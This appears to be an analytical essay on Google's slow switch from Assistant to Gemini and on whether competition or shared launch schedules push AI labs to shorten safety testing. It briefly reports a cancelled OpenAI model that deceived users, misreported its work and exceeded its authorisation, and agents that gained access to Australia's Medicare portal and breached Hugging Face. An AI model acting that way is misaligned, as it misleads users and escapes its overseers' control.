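*Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September* (Li, 2026) gives the dates for cars and watches. Under those dates, a driver may get Gemini or Assistant depending on whether the software comes from the car's own computer or a phone.

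Some phones also keep Assistant for now because Gemini doesn't support them. Sharma reported that their owners could keep using Assistant until Google finished retiring it more widely. Google's questions-and-answers page lists a minimum of 2 GB of memory for phones and tablets, and the owner must be in one of the more than 200 countries and territories where Gemini is available. The memory requirement is low because the assistant relies on an internet connection and Google's data centres. On the phone, the larger Gemini Nano model would take up most of that memory by itself.

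The replacement started much later on home speakers than on phones. Google relaunched its Google Home products around Gemini on 1 October 2025 and opened early access to the new voice assistant to some US users on 28 October. It planned to reach everyone with a compatible device in participating countries by early 2026, but did not add 16 countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, until April. The voice assistant was still in early access in late November, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026).

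Google was also still fixing basic faults in Gemini. It sometimes forgot which lights a person had just turned off, and sometimes replied that nothing was playing when asked to stop the music. Google fixed both faults in November. Keverenge wrote that some users were warming to the new assistant, especially after it became faster. A few days earlier, Google had announced when Assistant would stop working on home devices. Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, noted Google's promise that Gemini would be available on all of them, but expected problems on some older devices.

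### What could explain the delay

In a notice reproduced in BetaNews' *The switch from Google Assistant to Gemini will be slower than expected*, Kotthapalli wrote that Google was changing the schedule "to make sure we deliver a seamless transition", but did not explain what was preventing one. The Next Web wrote that Google had delayed the switch to improve Gemini's capabilities, which is plausible but was not Google's stated reason.

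Missing major features are unlikely to fully explain the delay, since Google had said in March 2025 that music, timers and lock-screen actions were ready. Old phones are an even weaker explanation. On the day Google announced the plan, 9to5Google's *Gemini replacing Google Assistant on Android phones later in 2025* (2025) reported that Google was exempting phones with Android 9 or earlier and less than 2 GB of memory.

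The connected devices may have mattered more. When Google removes Assistant from a phone, the owner also loses it on a paired watch, headphones and Android Auto, so Gemini had to work acceptably on all of these before Google could remove Assistant. BGR's *We Finally Know When Gemini Will Officially Replace Google Assistant* reported that Gemini was still rolling out to Android Auto in late 2025, weeks before the original deadline. The link between these devices and the delay is inferred from the schedule, but it would explain why Google could offer a good phone app and still not be ready to withdraw Assistant.

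Reliability is another possible explanation, though most of the detailed evidence comes from home speakers. Android Authority pointed out that the December postponement covered phones, watches and earbuds and did not affect Gemini for Home. Speakers have to deal with several people, many devices and background noise, so their faults may differ from those on phones. But people use both for alarms and timers, and faults would be more serious once Assistant was removed. Someone whose alarms stopped working could no longer go back to Assistant and would have to depend on Gemini while Google fixed the problem.

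### One model line, separate schedules

Sharing a model line does not appear to have forced Google to launch its products together, since almost 31 months passed between the release of the Gemini app and the first removals of Assistant from phones. In that time Google moved from Gemini 1.0 to at least Gemini 3.1. On home speakers, Google will have offered the two assistants side by side for about 21 months by August 2027.

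Even within one product, a team can move one part to a new model and upgrade the rest later, as Google did with its home assistant. In March 2026 Google moved answers to factual questions to newer Gemini models. By early May it had upgraded the assistant to Gemini 3.1, which also improved alarms, calendars and lists.

The case is weaker evidence about whether a shared model encourages early launches. Google was slow to withdraw Assistant, but it released the optional new phone assistant only two months after announcing Gemini 1.0, when the new assistant still lacked some of Assistant's features. Google could also delay the replacement because people could keep using Assistant. It had no such fallback for Bard, a new kind of product facing a popular competitor.

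## Does the shared schedule or competition explain the pressure to launch?

Competition explains more of the pressure on Google to launch quickly than a shared schedule, in which several products get a new model at the same time. OpenAI had far fewer products than Google in 2025, yet it cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Google has often released a model in one product before another. AI tools have sped up some of the work of building and testing models, but people who tested OpenAI's models said the testing had also become less thorough.

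### What each explanation predicts

Pressure to launch is any reason a company has to release a model before its testers would choose to. A shared schedule could create such pressure because a delay sets Google back in every product that needs the model. Another week of testing may hold up Search, the Gemini app and Cloud customers at the same time.

Each added product also gives Google another possible reason to delay a shared launch. Suppose six products share a launch date, and each has an independent 10% chance of not being ready. The chance that at least one is not ready is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), compared with 10% for a single product. Google can then postpone the whole launch, release the unready product later, or push that product's team to launch anyway. If products can launch later, sharing a model need not put much pressure on their teams.

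When companies compete, the harm from delaying a launch depends on what rivals do. Customers may move to a rival's better model, and investors may lose confidence. By contrast, better tools, if used well, could let a company release models more often without testing each one less, because AI can help write training software, find bugs and run tests.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
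|---|---|---|
| Shared schedule | Pressure rises when more products depend on one launch | Equally strong pressure when only one product is launching |
| Competition | Rivals with fewer products show the pressure too | Companies take their time while rivals overtake them |
| Better tools | Releases speed up, but testing need not become less thorough | Companies drop useful tests to save time |

These causes can also combine. Competition may make a delay expensive for each product, and a shared launch then adds those costs together.

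### OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testing of GPT-4, released in 2023, had taken six months. Testers had days for o3, a newer and more capable model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* put some testing periods at less than a week.

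The newspaper's sources blamed the wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had no search engine, office suite or phone system to supply, so a schedule shared across products like Google's cannot explain what happened there. But OpenAI used the same models in ChatGPT and its service for developers, so it had some shared launches too.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* repeats a slightly different reason from one person testing o3, who said the company wanted the technology out faster because there was more demand for it. Even a company without rivals would have a reason to hurry to meet demand, since waiting delays sales. But waiting costs much more when customers can go elsewhere, and the tester's remark does not separate the effect of demand from that of competition.

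OpenAI credited better tools. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency gain is plausible for tests in which software sends a model thousands of prompts and scores the answers. Some of the six months spent on GPT-4 may also have gone into inventing reusable tests, in which case the two periods do not represent the same amount of work.

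Automation doesn't help if a company skips a test, though. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These involve working with outside experts to fine-tune a version of the model on custom data and find out how dangerous it could become. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. People involved in the testing also complained of too few resources.

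They also disagreed with OpenAI about which version to test. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company kept changing afterward, while OpenAI said these checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said of AI companies generally that "they're all in a rush", but his remark is not evidence about Google's testers in particular. The closest comparison is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released that March after giving outside groups some weeks with an early version. That is longer than the figure of days for OpenAI, but it describes outsiders' access to one model, and Google has not disclosed how long its own staff had with the final version. The two figures don't support the idea that Google's larger set of products left its testers with less time than OpenAI's, but they are too different to rule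 it out.

### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

Competitive pressure does not always lead a company to launch. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users. OpenAI decided to focus on making its next models safer.

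OpenAI had strong reasons to release its new model. Its developer conference was about to begin, and Google was close to releasing Gemini 4. The model was meant for both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming product, so cancelling it affected two products at once. OpenAI cancelled it anyway, so neither a shared launch nor competition with Google is enough to force a release.

But a company under heavy pressure can still resist it. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks before the news came out, so cancelling the next version did not leave it with an old flagship. One of its agents had also gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, and others had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July. After those incidents, another unsafe model could have harmed OpenAI more than a missed launch.

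Nine days after the news of the cancellation, OpenAI published test results for an update to two other models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports tests of whether the models ignore restrictions, disregard warnings or deceive users, which are close to the faults that stopped Astra. It also reports tests for jailbreaks, mental health and false statements. One would expect this wide range if automation had made tests easy enough to repeat for each update. The range doesn't prove that OpenAI was thorough, because a company can run many tests and spend very little time on the results.

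Governments can also affect the timing. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. None of the three explanations covers such a request. A staged release therefore doesn't by itself show that the company wanted more time for testing or had escaped commercial pressure.

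### Why Anthropic asked others to slow down

Anthropic had fewer kinds of product than Google and was ahead of it for much of 2026, so it should be a good test of the competition explanation. But the evidence covers only its public position, not how many days its testers get.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI and stricter safety evaluation. He wrote that progress had sped up noticeably since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work of developing newer AI. Anthropic offered to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees so they could monitor its training and safety measures over the long term. OpenAI agreed with the call and said the pace of development had become an important subject inside the company in recent weeks, according to ifeng's Chinese article *Google Rumoured to Be Near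 a "Recursive Self-Improvement" Breakthrough* (2026).

Amodei's proposal that companies slow down together makes good sense if competition is a large part of the pressure to launch, because a company that could slow down without losing anything would not need its rivals to join in. If Anthropic alone spends another month on testing, its customers may leave for OpenAI or Google, but if all three spend the month, none of them falls behind the others. Outside evaluators would help, because without them each company would have to trust its rivals to keep their word.

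The proposal would also make sense if Anthropic wanted an advantage. Critics argued that large companies can comply with strict rules more easily than small ones and open-source projects, so a slowdown might protect the leaders' position. The motive would still be competitive, but the proposal would be little evidence of whether anyone had cut testing short. Later that month, TMTPost's *Suspected Gemini 4 Pro Leak Turns "AI Slowdown" into Empty Talk Again* (2026), another Chinese article, observed that none of the three companies had stopped releasing models despite the calls for a slowdown.

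### Google's race to catch up

Google's models trailed its competitors' that summer. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, found Google's best models roughly 15 points below the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on Artificial Analysis's index, and outside the top 15. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both ranked first on the index when Google released them. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Gemini was finished and that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory.

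Gemini researchers told Morris (2026) that they put that article up at their desks as motivation. Their account appears in *DeepMind: Our AI Models Improve Themselves*, a Financial Times interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu that Al Bayan published in Arabic. Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over Google DeepMind that month, said that of course such criticism affects people, and called leading in AI the company's top priority. This is good evidence that Google's staff felt the competition, but they could want to build a better model without wanting to test it less.

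Investors added to the pressure. In October Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after they reacted coolly to its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. Executives hoped the new models would win back users and raise profits, while some people feared that AI would reduce what Google earns from Search. Competition and the number of products are hard to separate here, because a rival's chatbot threatens Google more than it would a company without a search engine, even if Google launches each product separately.

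Google was behind, but it released only some of its models quickly. Before Gemini 4, it updated the faster and cheaper Flash model about every three weeks, from 3.6 to 3.7 to 3.8. It did not update the more capable Pro model during that time, even as rivals released new flagships. TMTPost found Google unusually quiet during those months. If competition simply made companies release sooner, Google should have updated Pro as well.

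Competition can also be a reason to hold a model back until it is strong enough, because a flagship that comes out behind its rivals may do a company more harm than good. Gemini 4 was already long-awaited when Kavukcuoglu told a conference in September that it was near, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. The extra time could have gone to testers, or it could equally have gone into training, leaving the testers under pressure at the end.

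### Who can delay a launch at Google?

Kavukcuoglu is also Google's chief AI architect. In that role, he coordinates with the chip design, cloud computing and main product teams, and helps settle disputes over scarce resources, above all Google's own AI chips. He told Morris that teams would inevitably compete for computing power and budgets, but that this was not a zero-sum game because their work fed into each other's.

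Launches with separate dates could still affect each other through the chips they share. A model needs computing power both to train and to answer users, and capacity set aside for one launch is not available to another team. If a launch slips, someone may have to renegotiate the allocation, which would create pressure to keep to the date. This is only a possibility, since Kavukcuoglu did not describe such a case. He also did not explain who can delay a launch for safety reasons or whether a product team may decline a new model.

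Google's earlier decisions give part of the answer. Its Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it presumably could have refused to release the model. In 2023, Bard's reviewers could recommend blocking the launch but could not stop it.

Product teams seem to have some freedom over when they adopt a model. Vertex AI customers waited weeks longer for Gemini 2.5 Pro than users of the Gemini app did, and Google's home assistant moved to newer models in steps. It's less clear that a team could keep refusing new models indefinitely, since Google withdraws old ones. But even a team that can wait only six months has much more time for its own tests than one that must launch on the day a model is released.

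Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders first, which shows that it can keep its most important model out of most products even when it is trying to catch up. Similarly, it has a separate schedule for replacing Assistant on phones.

Some launches fit the shared-schedule explanation better. Gemini 3 reached Search, the Gemini app and developers on the same day in November 2025, and Pichai wrote that it was the first time Google had put a new Gemini model in Search on day one. If shared dates add pressure, the pressure should have been higher for Gemini 3 than for Argon. People outside Google can't check this because they don't have the testing window for either model.

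The best-documented case of pressure at Google came from competition rather than a shared schedule. Managers hurried to launch Bard in answer to ChatGPT and overruled their reviewers, even though Bard was a single product and no other launch depended on it. A shared schedule may add to the pressure to launch, but that pressure can exist without one.

### How much faster has AI made Google?

Google DeepMind's October finding of no significant speed-up, which Decrypt reported, covers only "end-to-end" acceleration, according to its heading in Google's Argon report. That means the whole process of research and development, not each part of it. The finding may therefore be consistent with Kavukcuoglu's remark in November that AI was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases, although the two seem to conflict.

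The News International reported that the share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though most changes still needed human help.

Faster programming doesn't necessarily make the whole process much faster. If programming takes a fraction s of the total time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. For example, if programming takes 20% of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.22 times as fast, because training runs, experiments and decisions take as long as before. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could write most of Google's code without greatly speeding up its research.

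Google can also release models faster without making faster progress. The four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, balance speed and deep research differently. One research advance can lead to several such models, and releasing them separately means more launches. The October finding conflicts less with Kavukcuoglu's account than it seems to, because it was about progress and he was speaking partly about releases.

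Kavukcuoglu also gave Morris another explanation. He said Google had decided six or seven months earlier which investments it needed, and that these had produced results gradually rather than overnight. That dates the decisions to about April or May, just as AI's share of the programming began to rise. Because the investments and the new tools took effect over the same months, it is impossible to tell from the timing how much each contributed.

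Both accounts come from Google, which had something to gain from each. A finding of substantial acceleration would have brought Argon closer to a critical capability level in the company's own safety framework. In an interview read by investors, Google benefits from saying that AI is making the laboratory faster. These incentives don't make the accounts false, but an outside measurement would be stronger evidence than either.

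Neither account shows whether testing kept up. Better tools that speed up development more than testing can even add to the pressure on testers. Suppose a model takes six months to develop and two to test, so testing is a quarter of the total time. If AI cuts development to three months and testing still takes two, testing becomes 40% of the total. A manager who wants the next model sooner then has more reason to try to shorten the tests.
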